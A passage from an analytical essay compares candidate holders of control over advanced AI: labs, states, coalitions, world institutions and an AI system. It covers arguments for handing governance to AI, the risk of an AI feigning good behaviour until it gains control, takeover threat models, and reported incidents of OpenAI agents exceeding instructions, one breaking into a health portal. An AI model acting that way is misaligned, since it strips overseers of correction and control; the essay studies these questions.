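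Export enforcement is also the first item in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), which proposes a single agency to stop China evading controls and sanctions. (The list follows the order of the report's chapters, so its first item is not necessarily the top priority.)

Calls for the government to go further rest mainly on security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year's research into how to set up a national project, reports that these calls are growing. It concludes that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab, but warns that a national project would also be hard to secure. Outright nationalisation would probably need approval from Congress. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he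 had no power to do so alone.

The Manhattan Project analogy has also drawn criticism. Forethought's researchers argue that a satellite company is a better model than a bomb programme, because AGI is a general-purpose technology whose main uses will probably be commercial. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected that the analogy assumes rivals would let the United States finish. Even Aschenbrenner does not want to copy the secrecy of the original project, which was kept from the vice-president and Congress.

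American scientists on the original Manhattan Project also feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but Germany's programme never came close, and the United States finished its bomb after Germany had surrendered.

### Whether a democratic holder would stay democratic

All these plans assume that the government in charge will still answer to voters after it has gained enormous power. Aschenbrenner responds that the US military could already seize power, and that courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have prevented this for centuries. By contrast, he says, the special governance structures of AI labs collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

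This is a good reason to trust a government over a company, but a less convincing reason to trust a government with superintelligence. Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator's robotic army and police force would obey him perfectly, ending the risk of a coup or a popular revolt. In a democracy, the same machines would replace the generals Aschenbrenner relies on to refuse orders.

Amodei recognises this problem, noting that AI tools need very few people to operate them and so could bypass existing safeguards, some of which are already eroding in some democracies. His June essay proposes banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and making such weapons subject to court orders and legislation, possibly with judges or a legal panel holding an off switch. These measures would substitute legal checks for a soldier's ability to refuse orders, but legislators would have to adopt them before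 a government had the weapons and a reason to resist the checks.

Allies could provide another check. Aschenbrenner cites the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb and agreed not to use it against others without each other's consent. But in 1946 Congress passed a law that largely ended the sharing, and Britain had to build its own bomb.

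MacAskill argues that each member of a coalition will demand safeguards because it fears domination by the others, and that few democratic leaders want to become dictators. To keep the United States from taking over the project after creating AGI, he would give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the datacentres. If technically possible, he would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them required two-thirds of the founders. But half of the datacentres would be in the United States, so the switches would have to work even if American troops controlled the buildings.

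## A world institution or an AI system as the holder

Labs, governments and coalitions are competing in the race that a single holder would have to end, so their rivals have good reason to distrust them. Some writers would therefore give control of advanced AI to an institution that every country owns, or to an AI system that answers to no country. Governments have seriously negotiated over such an institution once, for nuclear energy.

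### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a group of advisers led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal told the US government that inspection alone could not prevent a nuclear arms race. The same plants could make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so inspectors in a nationally owned plant would have to guess its owner's intentions. The advisers proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous operation, from uranium mines to plutonium production. Any such plant outside the Authority's control would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

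Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's chosen negotiator, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June. He added guaranteed punishment for anyone who broke the rules, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. Acheson thought this addition would only put off the Soviet Union.

The two sides also disagreed about whether controls or disarmament should come first. The United States wanted to keep its bombs, about nine at the time, until the control system was working. Truman told Baruch not to "throw away our gun" before then. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months, and only later work out controls. He also refused to give up the veto.

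Each side wanted the steps taken in the order that protected it. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and give up its bomb programme while the Americans were still armed. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm with no way to check on anyone else. The Soviet Union also expected American allies to outvote it in any new authority. At the end of December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

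Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build the bomb, so perhaps no sequence of steps would have satisfied him. Nobody tried international ownership, so the episode is weak evidence about how well it would work. It is better evidence about how hard it is to establish international ownership when one side is winning a race. An AI version would face the same problem. American labs could keep their best models while inspectors entered Chinese datacentres, or give them up before anyone knew whether inspection worked, and one side or the other would object to each option.

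### A consortium or a shared laboratory

The closest AI equivalent to Baruch's authority is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in a 2023 paper of that name. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else and share the benefits, while work on narrow AI systems could continue outside it. A large training run anywhere else would itself be a violation, as a plutonium plant outside the authority would have been under Baruch's 1946 plan. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis do not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible or what rules would enforce it, the questions the Baruch Plan failed over.

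A "CERN for AI" usually means something much weaker than a single controlling actor. CERN, the European physics laboratory, lets countries share machines that none of them wants to pay for alone. Each member has one vote, and CERN publishes its results and does no military work. It had no power to stop American physicists from building a rival accelerator, which they did. In 2017 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for an AI laboratory on this model, and in 2023 Lewis Ho and colleagues suggested one for safety research in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. Such a laboratory would add a developer or help existing ones, but it would not be a singleton or even a hegemon.

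MAGIC would not be a singleton at first either. Its members would still control their own armies and taxes, and its ban on outside work would depend on them. But if MAGIC built a superintelligence, it would have the only one, and its members might then be unable to overrule it. Some plans named after CERN also ban outside work, and they belong in the same category as MAGIC.

A narrower ban might be easier to accept. Forethought argues that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that does AI research, and should promote helpful ones such as forecasting and ethical deliberation. It is uncertain whether developers can separate the two. In another research note, Forethought proposes a convention that would start when AI crossed agreed thresholds. The United States would pause frontier development for one month and convene other nations to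 draft treaties. One month may be too short, since Baruch and Gromyko had six months in 1946 to negotiate over a single weapon and did not reach agreement.

Governments are currently moving towards separate clubs. In July, 29 countries joined China's new World AI Cooperation Organization, and in September President Trump told the UN that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Decides?*

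### Kant's objection and the federalist reply

Even a world institution that everyone joined might turn out badly. Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that many separate states, even with the risk of war between them, are better than one power that absorbs the rest. He wrote that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, and that the resulting "soulless despotism" first stifles what is good in people and then collapses into anarchy. He thought a world republic was the rational goal but that states would not agree to one, so he settled for a voluntary league that could expand over time.

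Federalists reply that Kant's warning about despotism applies to an empire, and that a federation can be large without being despotic. Its members give it a short list of powers and keep the rest. James Madison argued in 1787 that a larger republic is safer because it contains so many interests that no single faction can easily control it. In *World Peace Through World Law* (1958), Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn applied this approach to the whole world. They proposed a stronger UN with a police force to keep every nation disarmed, but almost no powers beyond preventing war.

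This is a good answer to the claim that a world state must be despotic, but it is less reassuring about what happens if a limited one exceeds its powers. An enforcer has to be stronger than any member that cheats, so the members cannot stop it by force either. They have to rely on courts, elections and divided command inside the institution, and for MAGIC those checks would have to restrain whoever directed its AI. Kant's one consolation was that a despotism would eventually fall apart. AI makes that less likely, because a government with automated surveillance might not lose control as its territory grew.

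### Coherent extrapolated volition

If the danger lies in the people who run the institution, one response is to put an AI above them. Yudkowsky proposed the best-known version in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The AI would act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people they wished to be, rather than on anyone's current orders.

Yudkowsky's AI would act on the wishes of all humanity after correcting them for factual and moral mistakes. For example, if a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, giving him B follows what he wants. The AI would predict how each person's wishes would change with more knowledge and reflection, and act only where the resulting wishes converged. It would require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

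Yudkowsky also wanted to give people less reason to fight over who builds the AI. If every developer would extrapolate the same humanity, it should matter less which of them finishes first. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, this would lower enmity and so lead to safer choices. But rivals would have to believe that the winner had built such an AI and had done so correctly. Yudkowsky later said the idea was too complicated for anyone's first powerful AI.

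Bostrom's almost invisible machine enforcer might do little more than guarantee security, so it would need much shorter instructions. It might even increase the diversity of the society it protected, if that served its goals. But it would still need the power to stop any government or company that tried to build a rival. If it began to define security more broadly, nobody could force it back to its original task.

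### The handover debate of 2026

Support for giving AI this kind of authority acquired a name in the autumn of 2026. In October the essayist Scott Alexander published *Against Against Handover*. He distinguished "successionism", the view that AI should replace humans as rulers even at their expense, from "handoverism", which puts humans first but holds that aligned AI in control might serve them best. He finds handoverism plausible, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*

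Alexander's versions differ widely in how much power people keep. "President Claude" is an aligned AI that wins an election. In a "Parliament of Angels", each person has an AI representative that votes as that person would after thousands of hours of study. The most extreme version is "God". If people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, Alexander wrote, "I’d rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes this passage and objects that it's hard to see what role democracy, or most people's consent, would have.

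Teslo estimated that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the labs supports some version of handover, as does a higher share of people in core roles inside them. Others now repeat the figure, but it is an impression Teslo formed three weeks after moving to San Francisco. Dean Ball of OpenAI had already described a "silent consensus" that AI will take over institutions, whether or not that is good, in a lecture on 22 October. "I despise the silent consensus," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own.

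In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic, who said some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting it complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Castro (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman had used the phrase "terrible idea" about a gradual handover earlier in the month.

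Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks one can reasonably infer that Amodei supports handover from his writing and from other Anthropic leaders' more explicit statements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's denial consistent with his public record. Mowshowitz also traces the complaints of unnamed "top AI executives" largely to OpenAI, a competitor. The quotations Mills collected support Mowshowitz on the whole. In February Amodei said society should turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but he has also said people will want to stay in charge of many decisions even if they decide worse. These statements describe delegation and leave open who has the final say. The anonymous accounts are fair evidence of what some staff think, but not of company policy.

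It is easier to oppose handing control to AI than to find an alternative. Mowshowitz knows of only one alternative that is no worse, which is not to build superintelligence. He reports that Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants humans to keep control by using aligned AIs to monitor and contain misaligned ones. Barak thinks this would fail on the current path, and he doesn't know a good way to limit the pace of progress.

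### The case for handing over

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), is the fullest recent argument for handing control to AIs. The blogger argues that AI could be more virtuous than people, because developers can aim for virtue and evolution did not. It could also be far more intelligent, and fast enough to make decisions that humans would not have time to make. Bentham's Bulldog would hand over only to AIs that had shown they were aligned, coherent, good at philosophy and willing to revise their values, and that had already done well at smaller jobs such as running a company.

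The essay compares this to electing representatives, who also decide on other people's behalf. Voters can remove their representatives, but the essay says a full handover would eventually give AIs control of the legal system.

Bentham's Bulldog also guesses that a future run on a compromise between reasonable moral views would be worth less than 10% of the best possible one. A future without such guidance, which human control would probably produce, would be worth less than 10% of that. On these guesses, human control would achieve less than 1% of the possible value. If a failed handover is worth nothing, a handover with only a 2% chance of reaching the best future would still be better than human control. Bentham's Bulldog does not draw this conclusion and asks for strong evidence of alignment first. Still, anyone at a lab who believed these guesses would have a reason to attempt a handover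 that was very likely to fail.

*three thoughts on civilisational handoff* points out that a government, a coalition or humanity as a whole could make the handover, not only a lab that has won a race. *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies catch up first. Teslo considers this plan the most concrete account of handover.

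### Getting it right the first time

If nobody can stop an AI, nobody can correct it either, so its alignment has to be right before it takes control. Developers can only test it while they still have power over it. A system that wanted control for its own ends would have reason to behave well until it had that control, so even years of running a company honestly would not rule out such a motive. Bentham's Bulldog suggests also examining the AI's internal workings to find its motives, which would help if the methods were good enough.

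The requirement that the AI keep revising its values makes this harder. People would be trusting both the values it has when they test it and any values it might later reason its way to. Fixing the values in advance would avoid that problem but make any mistake in them permanent.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that keeping control of AI becomes infeasible once it is capable enough, so people may have to let AIs manage the risks and develop their own successors. It recommends handing this work to systems only slightly above the minimum capability required. That limits the damage if the first system is flawed, though its successors would still inherit the decisions it made.

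### Whose values and whose instructions

People might still disagree after any amount of reflection. Take two theories about how many people there should be. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare, while a critical-level theory counts only the amount by which each life exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 3, they rank these two populations in opposite orders:

| Population | Totalism | Critical-level theory |
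|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people with welfare 2 each | 2,000 | −1,000 |
| 100 people with welfare 10 each | 1,000 | 700 |

Yudkowsky's AI would do nothing where wishes conflict like this, which could leave it with little to do. Bentham's Bulldog would have the AI act as if a parliament of moral theories were voting, with seats in proportion to the views people would reach on reflection. In the essay's example, totalists hold 50% of the seats, people who care only about effects on particular individuals hold 30%, and critical-level theorists hold 20%. Whoever chose the voting rule would determine much of the outcome, because totalists could block any proposal but pass none alone under simple majority rule, and would decide everything if the largest group won outright.

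Somebody also has to decide whether the AI should consider only living people or also future generations, animals and digital minds. Bentham's Bulldog favours political rights for digital minds and expects that they would eventually make nearly all decisions because they would be so numerous. Whoever ran the computers could then choose the electorate by deciding which minds to create.

A lab that gave its own AI control of the world would still have written the AI's instructions, chosen whom to consult and decided when the testing was finished, even if it honestly did not want to rule. If the lab could still change the instructions, it would remain the holder and would rule through the AI.

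Human authority can also become a formality. *Types of Handoff to AIs* gives an example from the scenario *AI 2027*. A written specification requires an army of superintelligences to obey an Oversight Committee, but the AIs make nearly all the important decisions and even negotiate on their own. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks would not prevent this, because a committee that delegates enough tasks may no longer understand what it is approving.

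## The candidate holders compared

The table applies seven tests to each candidate holder. No candidate does well on all of them, and the holders best able to enforce rules tend to be the hardest to remove. Unless otherwise noted, each entry describes the holder before it has superintelligence. Many entries are judgements that the holder's supporters would dispute.

| Test | AI lab | Single state (US) | Coalition of democracies | World institution | AI system |
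|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to enforce | Weak; its own government is stronger | Strong at home, limited abroad | Strong; includes most of the chip supply chain | Whatever its members lend it | Near total with a decisive lead |
| Legitimacy | Lowest; no voters chose it | Good at home, poor abroad | Better, but most countries have little say | Highest | Depends on who installs it, and with whose consent |
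| People represented | Founders, trustees and some shareholders | About 340 million | About 760 million | About 8 billion, through their governments | Possibly everyone, but nobody has a vote |
| Internal checks | Board and staff | Courts, legislature, elections | Members can block one another | Members' votes, with a risk of stalemate | Only its own values |
| Removability | Its government can seize it | Voters can replace its leaders | Fixed term, shared kill switches | Members can withdraw support | None after a full handover |
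| Speed of decision | Fast | Fairly fast | Slower on major decisions | Slow | Fastest |
| Reaction of those left out | Its government steps in; rivals race | Rivals race, steal or attack | The same, from fewer countries | Mild, if the great powers join | Resistance, unless people trust it |

Superintelligence would change the first row most. A lab, state, coalition or world institution that controlled a superintelligence could enforce almost anything and would be hard for outsiders to remove. The holders would still differ in who could restrain them from inside, so anyone who expects such a large advantage should give most weight to internal checks.

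The AI system is the hardest candidate to compare with the others. It could take everyone's interests into account and act faster than any committee, but it would have no check except its own values. An AI installed by the lab that built it would also inherit that lab's lack of legitimacy.

### Forethought's ranking

In a January 2026 note, Forethought explained how the first AGI project could become a world government and ranked the project's possible leaders. It preferred a government to a company, several governments to one, a coalition of democracies to all states, and an interim arrangement to a permanent one.

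Its case against a company is that nobody has designed or tested corporate governance for controlling political power. If the company's AI obeys the chief executive, the likely result is autocracy. If it obeys the board, the chief executive might outwit the directors, collude with them or start ignoring them once the AI is powerful enough. Even if the board kept control, power would rest with the largest shareholders, who are a small part of society.

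On this view, several governments are safer than one because the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a version of the note posted on LessWrong, illustrates this with a simple model in which each democratic country's leader has a 20% chance of wanting to make the project autocratic. If *n* leaders would have to agree, the chance that they all want this is 0.2ⁿ, or 0.16% for four countries.

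The voting rules therefore matter more than the number of members. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States could make ordinary decisions alone, so *n* is 1 and the risk stays at 20%. Major decisions need at least six founders to agree, which lowers the risk to below 0.01%.

The model also assumes that leaders turn authoritarian independently of one another. If there were a 5% chance that a war or an economic crisis would turn them all authoritarian at once, adding members could not bring the risk below 5%.

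Although a coalition would have better internal checks than a single-country project, it would weaken one external check. Forethought notes that other countries might restrain a single-country project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment until they got access to the model weights. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder to threaten.

Forethought prefers control by democracies to control by all states, partly because the United States is unlikely to give up so much power to a global body, and pushing for one could lead it to go ahead alone. Forethought also argues that including everyone would add little to the range of moral views among those in charge. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million people increases the number represented by eight orders of magnitude, while expanding from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one more.

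The arithmetic is roughly right. MacAskill's nine founding countries have about 760 million people, and the world has nearly eleven times as many. But the logarithmic scale makes leaving out nine people in ten look minor. The scale may be reasonable for moral diversity, since the billionth person probably adds few new moral views, but it is a poor measure of fairness. In Forethought's own plan for an international project, MacAskill calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world’s population".

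On the same scale, a coalition is little better than one democracy. The United States alone has about 340 million people, and adding eight allies roughly doubles that, a gain of only about a third of an order of magnitude. The case for a coalition therefore has to rest on its checks on power.

Forethought prefers an interim arrangement because it doubts that anyone can design a good world government in advance. People could plan a better one later, after more thought and with AI's help. Until then, Forethought would give each country a fixed, weighted share of the votes. With one vote per person, a country could seize power by rapidly creating digital citizens. With one vote per country, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought admits that fixed shares could become very unfair as populations change, which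 is another reason to set an end date.

### The survey behind the 64%

Forethought also worries that a global democracy might choose authoritarian rule. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the armed forces. In the countries most likely to join an AGI project, the figure was 31%.

The question and the list of countries match those in a 2023 survey described in Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024). Pew's overall figure is much lower, with a median of 31% across the 24 countries and a range from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India.

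Forethought probably got 64% by weighting each country by its population. India has about two-fifths of the people in the 24 countries, so it alone would account for more than half of the 64 points. The weighted figure suits a world body with one vote per person, and the median suits one with one vote per country. But Forethought rejects both voting rules, so neither figure shows how a world body it might accept would behave.

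Pew counted anyone who thought at least one of the two systems would be good, and many of those people may also like democracy. When it asked people an open-ended question about how to improve their democracy, very few suggested replacing it. The share reached 1% only in Greece, Israel and Spain. According to The Independent, majorities in all but five countries rejected autocracy. The survey is therefore weak support for leaving most countries out, and the argument that the United States would refuse to join a global body is stronger.

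### Bostrom's shareholder-owned company

Bostrom (2025) is more favourable to companies. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, he proposes that one or more publicly traded companies build AGI under government rules. People and governments worldwide could buy shares, perhaps with a 20% limit for any one country. The host government could still block unsafe products or halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise the company.

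Bostrom describes versions of the model with one company and with several, and does not choose between them. In the single-company version, the government would help the chosen firm get far ahead, for example by restricting its competitors' access to chips, and that firm could become the single controlling actor. The version with several companies would be close to the present system. In a preamble to a later version of the paper, Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and says he is offering it for comparison, without a very high level of conviction.

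He argues that investors have reason to protect the arrangement. A rich or powerful person in a rival country who owned part of the leading company would lose money if their government sabotaged it. American investors would resist a seizure by their own government for the same reason. Company law is also older and better tested than any new treaty organisation would be.

He also disputes the assumption that a government project would represent more people. An American project would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He compares the options using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 when one person has everything. Even if all Americans had equal stakes in the project, the global coefficient would be about 0.96, compared with his estimate of 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership.

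This comparison counts against a purely American project but hardly against a coalition. If everyone in MacAskill's nine founding countries had an equal stake, the coefficient would be about 0.91, within Bostrom's range for shareholders. The coefficient also doesn't show who is left out. Bostrom concedes that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence, although governments and charities could buy shares for them.

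Owning shares does not necessarily bring control, as Anthropic's stock-market listing in November showed. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on almost everything shareholders decide, which leaves public investors with at most 49.9%, however many shares they buy. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their share, it follows the public vote.

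A separate trust elects most of Anthropic's board, so the founders do not have full control either. Four of the trust's five seats are filled, and its members include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The trust is a real internal check, but the public did not choose its members. Anthropic has spread its profits much more widely than its votes. Bostrom's model allows founders to hold shares with extra votes, though he says votes should ideally be spread widely.

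*Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* collects other objections. One is that the US government may be unable to promise credibly that it will never nationalise an AI company. Bostrom replies that this makes the model less likely to come about, but no less desirable. That answer is incomplete, because he presents feasibility as one of the model's main advantages. Wei Dai objects that the model would reward lab leaders and early investors for increasing the risk of extinction. Bostrom answers that society does not currently tax people for increasing that risk, and that moral blame is a better response than punishing them financially afterwards.

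### Where the ranking depends on the scenario

Forethought and Bostrom disagree less than their preferred holders suggest, because they have different situations in mind. Bostrom intends his model mainly for the period before full superintelligence, while courts can still enforce shareholders' rights and the government can still halt a company. Forethought asks what happens if the first project becomes strong enough to ignore the courts and the government, in which case shareholders' votes would count only if the company chose to honour them.

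Forethought says that it considers only how the possibility of a world government should affect the choice, and that other factors might outweigh this. The LessWrong version adds that putting a government in charge might make an extreme concentration of power more likely, since governments face fewer checks than companies do. Governments might also be worse at preventing a misaligned AI from taking over.

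Whether a government project is safer than a company depends on how likely each scenario is, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose choosing a government project over a company cuts the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 50% to 20% if the first project becomes a world government, but raises it from 2% to 5% if competitors soon catch up. The government project is then safer overall if the world-government scenario has more than about a 9% chance of happening. If the government project cut the 50% only to 45%, that threshold would rise to 37.5%. So a person who thinks the world-government scenario is unlikely can still rank the government project as safer, but only if they think governments would be much safer than companies in that scenario.

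One commenter on the LessWrong version rejects the whole comparison because they think AGI leads to an AI takeover no matter who starts out in charge. If so, the first four columns of the table hardly matter.

### Least legitimate, but already there

The available surveys suggest that even Americans, whose country is home to OpenAI and Anthropic, would not choose a lab. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 US adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who picked another answer, more than half chose a multinational or public-private partnership. Private firms and the US government each had moderate support. A public-private partnership could still give a lab a large role, so the result counts mainly against a lab acting alone.

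In a second survey of 2,000 US adults, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), technology companies came fourth as the choice to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. The people who knew least about what AI can do put technology companies first. The survey also gives little support to an AI system as the holder, since 65% thought that replacing human decision-making was a good reason not to build superhuman AI. The same share thought this about concentrating power in whoever creates it.

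Both surveys asked only people in the United States, but most of the people left out would live elsewhere. They would probably trust an American company even less, although Bostrom's model might soften this by letting them invest. He concedes that a collaboration between governments might seem a more dignified way to bring humanity into a new era, especially to countries that do not host the company.

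A lab's main advantage is that it already exists. Bostrom points out that no international organisation runs a frontier AI project, and that no national government is publicly known to run one. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* estimates that Bostrom's model would take months to set up, and that a national or international project would take years. These estimates are partly guesses, but the order is plausible. A treaty organisation would need members, money, staff and datacentres before it could train anything, while a lab already has the money, staff and datacentres.

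If AGI is only a year or two away, the choice may be between a lab under stronger rules and a government project set up hurriedly. Forethought expects a lab's success to lead to such a project anyway, one that doesn't include other countries.

A lab that accepts Forethought's ranking therefore has good reason to help governments prepare a better arrangement now, and to agree in advance when it would hand over control. Its head start is a much weaker reason to keep control, because the head start matters only until another holder is ready. A lab with a decisive lead could also decide for itself when another holder was ready.

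## The case for several centres of power, and whether they can stop a race

Supporters of several centres of power do not want to depend on a ruler who decides when to step down. They think power is safest when other powers can resist it, even if whoever holds it has good intentions. This position is much older than AI. It leaves open whether powers that can resist one another can also stop a race.

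### Madison's argument

The best-known argument for dividing power is Madison's *The Federalist 51* (1788), one of a series of essays urging New York to ratify the US constitution. Madison doubted that written limits alone would keep each branch of government within its powers. He argued that each branch also needed the means and the personal motives to resist the others, so its members should depend on the other branches as little as possible for their appointments and pay. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He added that controls on government would be unnecessary if angels governed. Supporters of handing power to a fully aligned AI hope it would be something like an angel, but Madison's design is for people who cannot be sure of that.

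He also thought that a branch's means of defence must match the danger of attack. He expected that the legislature would inevitably be the strongest branch, so his remedy was to divide it into two houses. By the same reasoning, a government that feared the leading AI lab might want a second lab of similar strength as well as a regulator.

Madison considered giving power to a ruler independent of society, who might protect the weak from the majority. He called this "a precarious security", because the ruler might side with the majority or act against everyone. He preferred to rely on the many competing interests of a large republic. His warning is also an objection to a benevolent hegemon, because only its benevolence would protect its subjects.

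But Madison wanted a federal government that could enforce its laws, with power divided between it and the states and then again within each. He also wrote that in anarchy even the strong will accept a government, because they are unsure of their position. His essay is a good argument for dividing whatever authority exists, but it does not show that several AI powers with nobody above them would keep the peace.

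### Scrutiny and variety

Competing labs scrutinise one another. Forethought points out that they also have a reason to publish safety research, because each wants to look more responsible than the rest.

The summer's incidents at OpenAI show why outside scrutiny matters. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, discovered that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites, which the company had not noticed. OpenAI learned in August that another agent had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. It then published a list of incidents that omitted the case.

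This is better evidence for independent inspectors than for having many developers, because Transluce does not compete with OpenAI. A single licensed lab could also have inspectors, but they would be easier to shut out if no other lab employed people who understood the technology.

Forethought argues that concentrated power also makes it less likely that humanity will explore many different kinds of future. If countries govern AI differently, each can see how the others' choices turn out and copy what works, whereas a world authority would have no other approach to compare with its own.

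### Buterin's defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has a programme for keeping power spread out, which he calls "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (*d/acc*, 2025). It would speed up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help attackers, provided that these technologies do not give more power to a central authority.

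He illustrates this with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. People carry pocket air testers that can detect the new virus, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from open-source instructions. About 60% of people wear masks when the testers beep and stay at home if infected. With better air filtering, that is enough to end the outbreak without a powerful authority taking charge.

Buterin agrees with Hobbes that when attack is easy, the result is a war of all against all and eventually rule by the strongest. He wants to make defence easier, so that people need a protector less. He distrusts protectors because "the center is often itself the source of risk". He gives two examples from Covid. Research funded by several major governments may have caused the pandemic, though this is still disputed, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne,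 which is better documented. He also thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules.

For AI, he would strengthen defences against the main ways a hostile system could take over, which are hacking, engineered diseases and manipulation. The objection he finds most compelling is that there may not be time. He considers two stopgaps:

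- **Liability.** Courts could make users, deployers and developers pay for the harm their AI does. Buterin would also consider holding the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks liable, which would give almost everyone a reason to improve their security.
- **A "soft pause".** If liability were not enough, the world could prepare to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. New industrial AI chips would need fresh signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them not linked to any military. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so nobody could quietly exempt an army.

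Under the soft pause, any of the three bodies could stop the chips, and all three would have to agree to keep them running. Giving each body the power to refuse is less dangerous than giving one the power to command, though a body could threaten to withhold its signature to get something it wanted. The scheme also works only if every major chipmaking country adopts it and older chips without the lock do not matter much.

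In the same essay, Buterin criticises Aschenbrenner's plan to win the race and then impose limits on China. He would rather limit everyone equally. But he also warns that slowing down is unstable, because whoever cheats most gets ahead. His programme therefore still needs an agreement that developers will keep, at least until the defences are ready. (He has since grown more critical of autonomous AI. In February 2026 he opposed "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*.)

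### Keohane on cooperation without a hegemon

In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane argued that cooperation can outlast a hegemon because countries keep it up out of self-interest. International institutions give them standing rules, so they do not have to negotiate every question afresh, and help them see who is keeping their promises. Institutions also link many issues, so a government that cheats on one risks its reputation on the others. Because institutions are harder to build than to maintain, members have reason to keep them even when nobody forces them to.

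One of his cases was the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries set up in 1974. It did little to stop its members bidding against one another for oil in 1979. When war between Iraq and Iran cut supplies in 1980, it had more success in persuading them to draw on their stocks instead.

Keohane's argument weakens the claim that only a single enforcer can make agreements last, but he was writing mainly about economic cooperation among wealthy market economies. A country that cheats on trade usually harms its partners slowly, and they can retaliate. He also accepted that American dominance had helped create the institutions he studied. AI developers have no comparable institution to inherit and would have to build one during a race.

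### When cheating does not pay

A simple repeated game shows what such an institution would have to do. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its safety level once, so the others can't punish a team that cheats, but real labs and governments deal with each other repeatedly.

Suppose two developers agree to keep to a safe pace. In each period, each receives *R* if both cooperate and *P* if both cheat. A developer that cheats while the other cooperates receives *T*, where *T* > *R* > *P*. Each side cooperates until it detects cheating, which takes *k* periods, and then races for ever. Each side values the next period at *δ* times the present one, with *δ* between 0 and 1. A low *δ* means a developer is impatient or thinks the game may end soon.

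Cooperating for ever is worth

*R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − *δ*).

A cheat gets *T* for *k* periods and *P* from then on, which is worth

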